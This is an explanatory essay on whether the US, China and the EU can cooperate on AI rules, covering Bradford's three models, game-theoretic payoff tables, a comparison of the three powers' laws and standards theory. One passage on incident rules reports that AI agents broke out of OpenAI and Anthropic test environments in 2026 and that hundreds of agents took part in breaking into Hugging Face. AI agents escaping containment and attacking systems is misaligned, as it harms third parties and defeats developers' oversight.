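# Can AI-developing nations and firms cooperate, and why do the American, Chinese and European models not converge?

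## Who would have to cooperate, and on what

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) comes from a small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. The United States, China and the European Union write most of the rules that these companies have to consider. The companies compete for customers and for the technical lead, and the American and Chinese governments compete for the economic and military power that the lead may bring. These rivals still have a reason to cooperate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a capable system built in one country can harm a rival country, and that neither can manage this risk alone. Scholars of international relations have long studied how rival states reach agreements on trade, money and weapons, and why some of those agreements last.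 Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

### The powers and the firms

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent in China. Europe has far fewer prominent developers. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI systems behave in strategic situations, covers fifteen models, of which twelve came from American companies, three from Chinese ones and none from the European Union. This is one research group's selection, not a full count, but it gives a fair idea of where the industry is concentrated.

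All these companies depend on compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems and the calculations those chips carry out. Compute is also where governments have intervened most directly in the rivalry. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China to protect its own advantage.

In the United States, the president and the executive agencies deal with foreign powers, while Congress and the states can pass laws that bind developers. In China, the leadership of the Communist Party sets the direction, and state bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration write and apply the rules. The European Union is a bloc of 27 states. Its Commission proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the member governments then adopt, but each member remains responsible for its own national security. The Union can therefore promise a foreign government a good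 deal about what a company must do to sell a model in Europe, but nothing about how the French army will use one.

### Bradford's three models

*Digital Empires* (2023), by Columbia Law School professor Anu Bradford, gives the usual account of how the three powers differ. The book covers the whole digital economy, including AI.

Bradford describes the American model as market-driven. It protects free speech, an open internet and the incentive to innovate, and gives the government a small role. She attributes this restraint to the economic argument that intervention makes markets work less well and the political argument that it threatens individual liberty. National security is the accepted exception. Critics say the model has let companies collect and exploit personal data at the expense of privacy and, ultimately, democracy.

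China's model is state-driven. The government wants technological dominance, social harmony and control over what citizens say to one another. For years it regulated its technology companies lightly and let them grow. In return, according to Bradford, they carried out surveillance and censorship for the Party. The government later used antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent because it thought the largest companies had become too powerful. In Bradford's view, both the early leniency and the later severity served the same aim of state control over the digital economy.

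The European Union's model is rights-driven. Its regulation is meant to uphold fundamental rights, preserve democratic institutions and spread the gains from technology fairly. European law protects free speech but balances it against human dignity and privacy. According to Bradford, Americans worry that governments do not understand technology, while Europeans worry that technology companies do not understand constitutional democracy. Critics often say the European model smothers innovation, and they point to how few large technology companies Europe has produced.

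Bradford acknowledges that these models are tendencies. They describe what each power falls back on when it has to choose, though Washington does not always put markets first, nor Brussels rights. Events have since blurred the models further. In a 2025 reply to reviewers of *Digital Empires*, Bradford concedes that the American government has adopted elements of the state-driven model, including export controls, and that the European Union is losing confidence in its own model. In 2026 the Trump administration placed an embargo on the latest models of Anthropic, an American company. According to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, the European commissioner in charge of technological sovereignty called it "another wake-up call". Huq (2025), reviewing Bradford's book, accepted the Chinese label but questioned the other two, and asked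 whether the rivalry is really between "three empires". Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless keeps the threefold division on the ground that these powers still set the pace for everyone else. That seems a good enough reason to start from it, although the labels are safest as a guide to what each power will find hard to give up.

According to Bradford's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, the United States also spreads its model abroad through companies, China through infrastructure and the European Union through regulation. Regulation is why the European Union has a role in negotiations even though it has few frontier developers.

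### Four things that "cooperation" can mean

Cooperation means giving something up or accepting a limit for a joint gain, on the understanding that the other side does likewise. In *After Hegemony*, a classic study of how states manage the world economy together, Keohane distinguishes cooperation, which requires each side to adjust its behavior, from harmony, in which each side's self-interested policy already helps the other. If American and Chinese developers both test their models carefully because their customers insist on it, that is harmony. Bucknall and colleagues define cooperation more broadly, to include governments that declare a shared aim and then pursue it separately, as ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did in the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024.

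People who call for cooperation on AI may mean any of four things. The easiest is exchanging information. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a dialogue on AI, and their governments announced a new one in September 2026. Academics routinely exchange information across borders. In AI safety research, Chinese researchers overtook British ones in 2017 as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors.

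Common technical standards require more cooperation, because the parties must agree on one way of building, describing or measuring a system. The American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies set up to test advanced models, ran a joint testing exercise, and such results are useful to both sides only if they measure the same way. Those two countries are allies. Bucknall and colleagues worry that joint safety work between rivals could expose secrets, help the laggard catch up or make everyone's systems more capable as a side effect. They consider research on shared protocols and on verification, or checking that another party keeps an agreement, among the safer places to begin.

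Common safety duties, under which each government requires its own developers to take the same precautions, are harder still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest mandatory safety testing and monitoring for dangerous capabilities as rules that rivals could share without capping how capable a system may be. Such duties take time and money, so a country that enforces them while its rival only pretends to will lose ground.

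Mutual limits on development, in which the parties agree not to build something, or not to build it yet, are the hardest kind of cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a pact not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The closest the United States and China have come is their November 2024 understanding that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That understanding restricts one use of AI but not its development.

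Convergence means that different jurisdictions come to require the same things of developers. This can happen without negotiation, if each government copies a rule it likes. Governments can also cooperate without converging. The nuclear understanding, for example, did nothing to bring American and Chinese rules for developers closer together.

### Three games and their remedies

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers three standard explanations for why governments fail to make an agreement that would benefit them all. The tables below use the payoff format from Aggarwal and Dupont's textbook chapter, *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*. In each cell, the first number is A's result and the second is B's; 4 is the best and 1 the worst. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing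 only its own choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two states choose whether to race, which means developing AI at full speed, or to restrain themselves.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. A promise of restraint changes nothing, because each side still gains just as much by breaking it. The remedy is to enforce restraint with a penalty that makes racing the worse choice. If the numbers are amounts and not just a ranking, any penalty above 1 is enough.

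Aggarwal and Dupont argue that institutions for this purpose must resemble binding contracts, and they cite the European Court of Justice and the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure. States that expect to deal with each other again can sometimes do without a court by responding to a breach with one of their own. Such retaliation works badly when a government cares little about the future or cannot tell whether the other side cheated.

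The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both hold their positions, while either can shoot a hare alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is each side's best result and mutual restraint is its second best. The stag hunt reverses that order, so mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
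| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer restraint. Mutual racing would be a coordination failure, an outcome that all parties like less than another stable outcome but that none can escape by acting alone. Preventing it does not require punishment, because neither side wants to race against a restrained rival, but each side needs confidence in the other. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain itself. If we treat the numbers as amounts again, A should restrain itself when 4*p* + (1 − *p*) is greater than 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above one half. Anything that raises *p* helps, so the remedy is assurance, for instance through inspections. In a stag hunt, good information can be enough without any change to the payoffs. Dung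 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same distinction between verification, which supplies information, and enforcement, which changes the payoffs.

In a different game, the battle of the sexes, a husband and wife want to spend the evening together, but he prefers football and she prefers the opera. Regulators in the same position want a common rule, but each prefers its own.

| | B: "your rule" | B: "my rule" |
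|---|---|---|
| **A: "my rule"** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A: "your rule"** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

The two sides share a rule in the top-left cell, where it is A's, and in the bottom-right, where it is B's. Both cells are equilibria, so an agreement, once made, needs little policing. Choosing between the two rules is harder. Aggarwal and Dupont recall that Britain and the United States agreed during the Second World War that the world needed a new monetary order, and then fought over whose plan it should follow. To settle such a dispute, the two sides have to bargain over whose rule to adopt, perhaps compensating the loser on some other issue. When each side insists on its own rule, either would gain by giving way, so this simple game cannot by itself explain why separate rulebooks should last.

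Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argued that broad multilateral institutions can work well where states need to agree on a common choice, but are poorly suited to problems where each state is tempted to cheat. A forum that could produce a shared testing standard might therefore be useless for policing a limit on AI development.

Governments have to estimate the payoffs themselves, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how much depends on those estimates. They begin with the view of those who favour racing, that the first to build AGI gains a decisive advantage, which yields a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of winning, because rivals may steal the winning model or sabotage the project, and raise the value of mutual restraint, because cooperation would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The result is a stag hunt, but it depends heavily on the second adjustment.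 After the first alone, racing is still never worse than restraint in their figures, and the benefits added by the second depend on cooperation going well. A government that expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage, or doubts the benefits of cooperation, will still see a prisoner's dilemma.

Cobben and colleagues match capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and standard-setting to the battle of the sexes and similar games. These matches are loose. When they had an AI model sort 1,612 catalogued AI risks by the games that could describe them, it found strategic interaction in 604, and those risks fitted an average of three games each. The instructions favoured counting a game as a fit, so the average probably overstates the ambiguity, but a negotiator could still easily mistake one game for another and apply the wrong remedy.

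### What each kind of evidence can answer

Legal texts show what each power now requires of developers, and so how far apart the three are. Theory has to assume the parties' aims before it can work out what they would do. Laboratory experiments test whether people behave as the theory predicts, but the stakes are necessarily small. Role-play exercises, surveys and forecasts record what people who know the subject would do or what they expect, which is weaker evidence about what governments will do under pressure.

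The history of earlier technologies can show whether rivals have ever kept agreements of this kind, and under what conditions, provided that the technology resembles AI in the respects that mattered. Technical studies of verification address whether one side could detect a breach, and how quickly. The most direct evidence is what governments and companies have already agreed about AI and whether they kept to it, but that record covers only a few years.

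## What the laws and policies of the three powers show

Of the three powers, only the European Union has a single binding statute for the developers of general-purpose AI models. In the United States the binding duties come mostly from individual states, and in China from a series of administrative rules, each covering one kind of service. These differences make the texts hard to compare. A long European statute can look stricter than a short Chinese rule even when only the Chinese rule would keep a product off the market. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) offers a fixed taxonomy to avoid common errors in such comparisons. A simpler method is to ask the same questions about each power: what a developer must do before release, who tests the model, which incidents the developer must report, what content the rules control and what penalties apply.

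### The European AI Act and the Omnibus

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, separates ordinary general-purpose models from those with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in the second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the duties. Every developer must document its model, tell the companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The developer of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it, run organised attacks on it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. An open licence does not by itself lift these duties. They began on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. Companies can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary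 code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral.

For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined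 informal talks with the Office. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026 but have been postponed. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that it hoped would save companies up to €5 billion by 2029. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a two-part comparison by the doctoral researcher Xiaotong Sun, links the delay to technical standards that the European standards bodies were unlikely to finish in time. The Omnibus became law in July 2026. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.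 Parliament and the member governments also added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### American states and a reluctant federal government

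The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that, as Mok recounts, had included requirements to report safety tests. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Congress had been less willing to act against the states. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a National Policy Framework, which the University of Turku analysis describes. The framework would leave consumer protection and procurement to the states, but bar them from regulating model development or making developers liable for misuse by third parties. It also discourages creating a new federal regulator. Congress would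 have to enact the framework, since an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The White House Accord of September 2026, which several developers signed, is voluntary.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new model when they release it. Another California law, AB 2013, requires public summaries of training datasets (*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, 2026).

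New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes duties much like those of SB 53 but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when AI plays a part in decisions such as hiring.

### China's filings, labels and voluntary frameworks

China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, written jointly by seven departments, require a company whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. By the end of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had counted 748 generative services with completed filings. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content both in a form people can see or hear and in the file's metadata.

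Rules on human-like AI followed in July 2026. They mainly target companions, which *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes as chatbots for personalised, emotionally intense interaction. The rules address emotional manipulation and the protection of minors. Providers must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, let them leave without obstruction, and carry out a security assessment at launch and again when the service passes certain numbers of users.

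China's incident-reporting rules are part of cybersecurity law. Measures in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The measures cover networks rather than models, though a break-in by an AI system would probably fall under them. China relies on voluntary documents to address the gravest dangers of frontier models. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which technical bodies under the Cyberspace Administration published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI for weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI went further in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which proposes "red lines" that no model should cross.

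### The same five questions

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Document the model; if it has systemic risk, evaluate it and reduce the risks | No general federal duty; California requires a published risk plan and a report on each model | Security assessment and filing for services that could sway opinion |
| **Who tests** | The developer, plus outside evaluators under the code of practice; the Commission may test too | The developer; California makes it disclose the role of any outside evaluators | The provider, under official review; government-organised experts for high-risk work |
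| **Incidents** | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | California: critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; New York: 72 hours, from 2027 | Serious cybersecurity incidents, within hours |
| **Content** | Disclosure of AI-generated content; ban on "nudification" systems | Federal crime to publish intimate images without consent; labelling only at state level | Political limits, double labels, rules for companions |
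| **Highest penalties** | 3% of turnover or €15 million for general-purpose models; 7% or €35 million for banned systems | California: $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service; up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |

The three powers differ most in how they control the release of models, though the entries on release don't make this clear. *AI Governance in China* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds that China assesses security before release and includes national security in the assessment, while American and European practice stresses continuous risk management after deployment. A Chinese regulator can hold back a chatbot because of what it might say about politics, while a European or Californian developer decides whether its model is ready and then gives its reasons to the regulator or the public. If the three powers agreed to recognise one another's "safety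 assessments", they would be treating quite different procedures as equivalent.

The Union has pressed hardest for testing by outsiders. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, said in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's text requires adversarial testing but does not specify that outsiders must carry it out. That expectation comes from the voluntary code. China's ethics guideline of April 2026 goes further in one respect, because government departments organise the expert review of high-risk work. High-risk work includes systems that can influence public opinion or human emotions, so the category overlaps only partly with what Europeans mean by systemic risk.

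The incident rules were tested in 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the environments in which OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating them. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which of them had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

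Some lawyers doubt that the Act covered these events, because it applies to models on the market and the models involved were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the European market. A court may reject this broad reading. California's law leaves less of a gap because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally.

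### Closer on paper, less so in enforcement

In 2025 and 2026 the three powers' rules on content became more similar. China's labelling measures, the Union's transparency rules and various American state proposals all require disclosure when content is AI-generated. The second part of University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* calls this a notable convergence. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent and required platforms to remove them. A European ban followed in December 2026. Europe and California both require public summaries of training data. China's labels, as *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* observes, apply to what a model produces and not to its sources.

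The three powers also have some overlap on frontier safety. California's statute, the European code and the Shanghai framework all call for developers to set out in advance which dangers they will look for and what they will do about them. Negotiators could start there, but the texts differ in legal force. California's statute is law, the European code is a voluntary way of complying with a law, and the Shanghai framework is not binding. The University of Turku analysis concludes more broadly that all three powers have adopted risk-based regulation. That seems too generous to Washington, because the federal evidence is a policy document that endorses a proportionate approach, and a government can endorse an approach without enacting it.

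On frontier models, the American federal government moved away from Europe. It dropped its test-reporting requirements about six months before the European duties began, and then tried to stop the states from filling the gap. Europe moved some way towards the American position when it postponed its high-risk rules, while California moved towards the European one. Whether the United States is converging with Europe therefore depends on whether one means the federal government or California. The overall pattern comes close to Huq's prediction in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* that conflict between the United States and China would confine common solutions to the less important questions.

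The three powers agree even less on enforcement. Europe has begun with requests for information, the mildest of its new tools. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, calls the Office's approach before August 2026 very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have prepared. In a November letter, which Uuk summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the Union's leaders to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the Union to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

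Chinese officials enforce their rules more often, but against other targets. They have acted against services that failed to file, against the misuse of deepfakes and, in February 2026, against websites that impersonated DeepSeek. The last action protected a leading Chinese developer rather than restraining one. Zhang (2024) described China's regulation of its AI companies as strategically lenient. She thought this leniency could give the companies a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, at the risk of accidents or even disasters.

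Even if all three powers require a label, the text of their rules doesn't show whether companies attach it, whether anyone checks, or whether the governments want it for the same reason. Brussels may want to inform the public, while Beijing may care more about tracing a statement to its source. These laws also don't cover everything that rivals fear. The AI Act, for instance, excludes military systems. A government considering restraint needs to know what the other side's developers will do, in the laboratory as well as on the market, and statutes are weak evidence of that.

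### Whether Europe's rules still spread

Rules can also converge through imitation. In what Bradford calls the Brussels effect, multinational companies follow European rules everywhere because the European market is too large to give up, and other governments then copy the rules. Data protection is the standard example. Mok doubts that AI rules will spread the same way. Many countries now want models trained on their own languages, and national companies to build them. The United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls, while the European Union finds it much harder to agree on a single industrial policy than to pass a law. Even in France and Germany, some in industry and government consider the AI Act too heavy a burden on young companies.

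Huq adds that companies can increasingly tell where a user is and offer a different version of the product in each country, so complying with European rules need not change what they sell elsewhere. He does grant Bradford one clear case, Colorado's 2024 AI law, which sorted AI systems by risk, as the EU's does. The state later postponed the law.

The wider record mostly supports the doubters. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions as of August 2026. Of the five outside the three powers, it finds a comprehensive AI statute only in South Korea. Britain relies on its existing regulators, Japan and Singapore use guidance extensively, and India combines data-protection law with AI institutions that are still taking shape. The study chose its eight cases for variety, so they do not represent the rest of the world. But the newsletter techieray finds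 a similar pattern among newcomers: Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia all started with data protection rather than a dedicated AI law. Europe's influence was greatest in data protection, and its data-protection law may be spreading further than its newer AI law.

Yao Xu, a scholar at Fudan University, told Southern People Weekly that the Trump administration's framework was unlikely to win the recognition abroad that Europe's data law once did, since it might not even find agreement at home. Europe still has its market, which was enough to get the leading American developers to sign its code, but the code binds them to very little outside Europe.

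### Huq and Li on the three models

Given this mixed record, the three models may not describe anything real. Huq looks at what governments do rather than what they profess. He points out that military spending gave rise to Silicon Valley and that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing. Washington also uses American companies' central place in world communications and finance to pressure other states, which is hard to explain by a belief in free markets.

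Europe looks less devoted to rights than its label suggests. The treaties that began European integration in the 1950s covered markets but not individual rights. Five years after the Union's data-protection law took effect, about 85% of the complaints before national authorities were still undecided. Huq concludes that American and European privacy law differ only in emphasis. He keeps the Chinese label because China uses digital tools for political control on such a large scale, though he thinks its privacy law also responds to public anger over the abuse of data. He also objects that Bradford's model is hard to refute because it describes only tendencies, so she can concede any counterexample.

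According to the University of Turku analysis, Wenlong Li (2026) finds the typology valuable but too static. It leaves out conflicts between domestic interests, the gap between formal texts and enforcement, and the way regulation and industry shape each other. Li's phrase "New California Effect" refers to the influence that one state exerts through its early laws on data and AI. The fight between Washington and the states supports his criticism, since a single American model cannot easily describe both sides.

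Other scholars group the powers differently. A Chinese study, *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, describes the European approach as paternal and the American one as a guardian's, and places China with Britain under "companion regulation". CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, counts two emerging digital empires and does not include the European Union among them.

A defender of Bradford could fairly answer much of this criticism. Huq's evidence about Europe comes largely from privacy law and economic integration, and he wrote before the Commission could enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Even if enforcement is slow, governments still differ in what they may lawfully demand. The Commission can now require documents from any such developer and take its model off the market, while no comprehensive federal statute gives an American agency that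 power. The embargo on Anthropic need not count against Bradford either, since her account of the American model makes an exception for national security.

Huq also identifies three types. He calls the American system "digital political capitalism", the European one "the simulacra regulatory state" and the Chinese one "party-state capitalism". He and Bradford disagree less about how many systems there are than about what produces them. She emphasises ideas, while he emphasises the interests of elites that span government and industry. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey of Chinese and American policy up to May 2026, gives Huq some support. It finds that the two countries have comparable ambitions and traces their different paths to the structure of their industries and regulatory frameworks.

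The disagreement matters for negotiation because a government might give up rules it keeps out of interest if the offer is good enough, but will be slow to trade away rules it keeps out of conviction. Legal texts cannot settle which motive is at work, because both fit the same rules. The Omnibus contains evidence for both. The Commission postponed the high-risk duties in view of costs and unfinished standards, and the legislators who accepted the delay restored some of the obligations the Commission had wanted to drop.

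## Theory of standards: why three powers may keep three sets of rules

Economists have long studied a similar problem in industry. Companies that make telephones or video players often want their products to work together, but each wants its own design to become the standard. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, treat this as a battle-of-the-sexes game. The company whose design wins gets an extra benefit, for example because it owns the patents or has a head start in production.

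Rules for AI are partly like this. A developer that faces one rule instead of three can run one set of tests and write one set of documents. A government whose rule becomes the common one doesn't have to rewrite its laws, and its own companies already comply. But two telephones with different protocols cannot connect at all, while a developer can follow three sets of rules if it pays for the extra work.

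### An example with three powers

Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each start with their own rule. A power gains 3 for every partner that uses the same rule, gains 4 for using its own rule (the home gain), and loses 1 if it switches. These numbers are invented. The right-hand column shows the results when the home gain rises from 4 to 7. The "host" is the power whose rule others adopt.

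| | Home gain of 4 | Home gain of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Three separate rules** | 4 each | 7 each |
| **One power switches** | Host 7, switcher 2, third power 4 | Host 10, switcher 2, third power 7 |
| **All use one rule** | Host 10, others 5 each | Host 13, others 5 each |

If the home gain is 4 and the European Union alone adopts the American rule, it gives up that 4 for a gain of 3 and loses 1, which leaves it with 2. The same holds for any power that moves alone, so three separate rules are an equilibrium. A common rule is also an equilibrium, because a power that went back to its own rule would get at most 4 instead of 5. All three prefer the common rule, so keeping separate rules is a coordination failure.

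This failure can be avoided, though. Once the European Union has switched, China does better by following (5 against 4), and the Union would go first if it were sure of this. Farrell and Saloner (1985) found in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get trapped in an inferior standard, but that firms with incomplete information can. In the example, let *q* be the probability that Europe assigns to China following. Going first is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) to Europe, which is more than 4 only if *q* is above two thirds. Even a power confident that others would follow has a reason to wait, since it would get 10 if they adopted its rule instead.

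A payment from the United States to the European Union could start the process. The American payoff rises from 4 to 7 when the first partner joins, so the United States could pay the European Union 2.5 and leave both with 4.5, even if China never joined.

With a home gain of 7, a power that switches gets only 2 if it moves alone and 5 if the third power also joins, so none should switch, whatever it expects the others to do. Divergence now reflects conflicting interests, and better information won't help. Payments between the powers still might, because the three would get a total of 23 from a common rule and only 21 from separate ones. The host could pay each of the others slightly more than 2 and still come out ahead.

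More generally, if the home gain is *h*, three separate rules are worth 3*h* in total and a common rule is worth *h* + 16. If *h* is below 5, each of the other two powers would willingly join a common rule if it expected the other to join. Between 5 and 8, they would join only if someone paid them. Above 8, separate rules are better even for the three powers as a group.

### Committees, markets and delay

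Parties that want a common standard can negotiate one, or commit to their own and hope that the others follow. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared these methods in a simple model. In a committee, the parties talk before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In the market, each can commit to a standard at any time, which works if one party moves first but fails if two commit to different standards at once. The committee was slower but reached a common standard more often, and it did better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. A hybrid, in which the parties negotiated but could also act alone, did best.

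Standards committees are slow because each party waits for the other to give in. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) call this a war of attrition and say it arises because standards bodies often bargain without side payments or compromises on substance. They found that letting a neutral party break the deadlock can help, even if that party knows nothing about which proposal is better. A regulator can play this role inside a country, but no comparable authority stands above Washington, Beijing and Brussels.

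Timing also matters because, according to *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, committee members often have vested interests in incompatible positions by the time they meet. Farrell and Simcoe cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, where delays grew as the internet became commercial. The three powers wrote much of their AI law before negotiating anything, so they resemble companies that have rushed to market with different designs. However, laws are easier to change than factories. The European Union, for example, postponed its high-risk duties only two years after adopting them.

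These results mostly come from models. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge there is little systematic evidence on how the different routes to a standard perform. The 1988 comparison also concerns parties that would rather agree than stay apart. In the example with a home gain of 7, a committee could meet for years without finding a rule that all three wanted.

### Power and the cost of adjustment

The economic models leave open whose standard wins. In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner answered that national power decides. He studied global communications, where he thought governments usually saw what they could gain together but disagreed over which of several efficient arrangements to choose. An arrangement is efficient in this sense if no change could benefit one state without making another worse off. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from a distance),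 power was unequal, states disagreed on basic principles, and no common regime emerged. In telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies, no state could settle the matter alone, and governments created common rules, which they changed when the balance of power changed.

If Krasner is right, a common AI rule would probably favour whichever power could best manage without one, and would be open to renegotiation whenever another power caught up. He still assumes that some arrangement would be better for everyone.

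Daniel Drezner, of Tufts University, dropped that assumption in his book *All Politics Is Global*, which he summarised in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007). He holds that agreement among the great powers is necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. He defines great powers as governments with very large markets, which at the time were the United States and the European Union. Whether they agree depends on what each would gain and on its adjustment costs, the economic and political costs of changing its rules. These costs are highest when the affected groups, such as farmers, cannot easily move to another business and so fight to keep the rules they have. When the costs are high enough, the great powers do not agree.

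Drezner tested the theory on four subjects. The two powers coordinated on the technical management of the internet, where they had much to gain and little to change, and left much of the work to private bodies. They did not coordinate on online privacy and speech. American and European rules on genetically modified food remained different, each side promoted its own in friendly international forums, and the rest of the world split between them. The two powers agreed on financial standards and used small clubs of states to get round resistance from developing countries. Drezner admits that his study of drug patents fits the theory less well, because activists won an exemption for public health in 2001, although he argues that the great powers later narrowed it.

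Four cases are a small sample, and adjustment costs are hard to measure. If the main evidence that these costs were high is that negotiations failed, the theory's explanation of failure is circular. Its best support comes from internet policy, where the same two powers agreed on technical management but not on speech or privacy.

China has since joined the great powers. Drezner concludes in *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham* that any truly global economic regulation now needs its consent. He also argues that the battle of the sexes is the wrong game for some standards, such as electrical sockets. A common socket would be convenient, but rewiring whole countries would cost far more than buying adapters. This corresponds to the example with a home gain above 8.

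### Regulatory arbitrage

Companies also affect whether separate rules last. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while continuing to sell in the place with stricter ones. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) analyse this with a dynamic game in *AI regulation*. A government regulates what happens on its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market or move the regulated activity elsewhere. The government can tolerate this or extend its law to conduct abroad, and other governments respond.

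Google Books shows the early steps. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, and offered the service to Europeans without incurring European copyright liability for the scanning. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 is an example of a government's counter-move. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress extended search warrants to data that American companies hold abroad.

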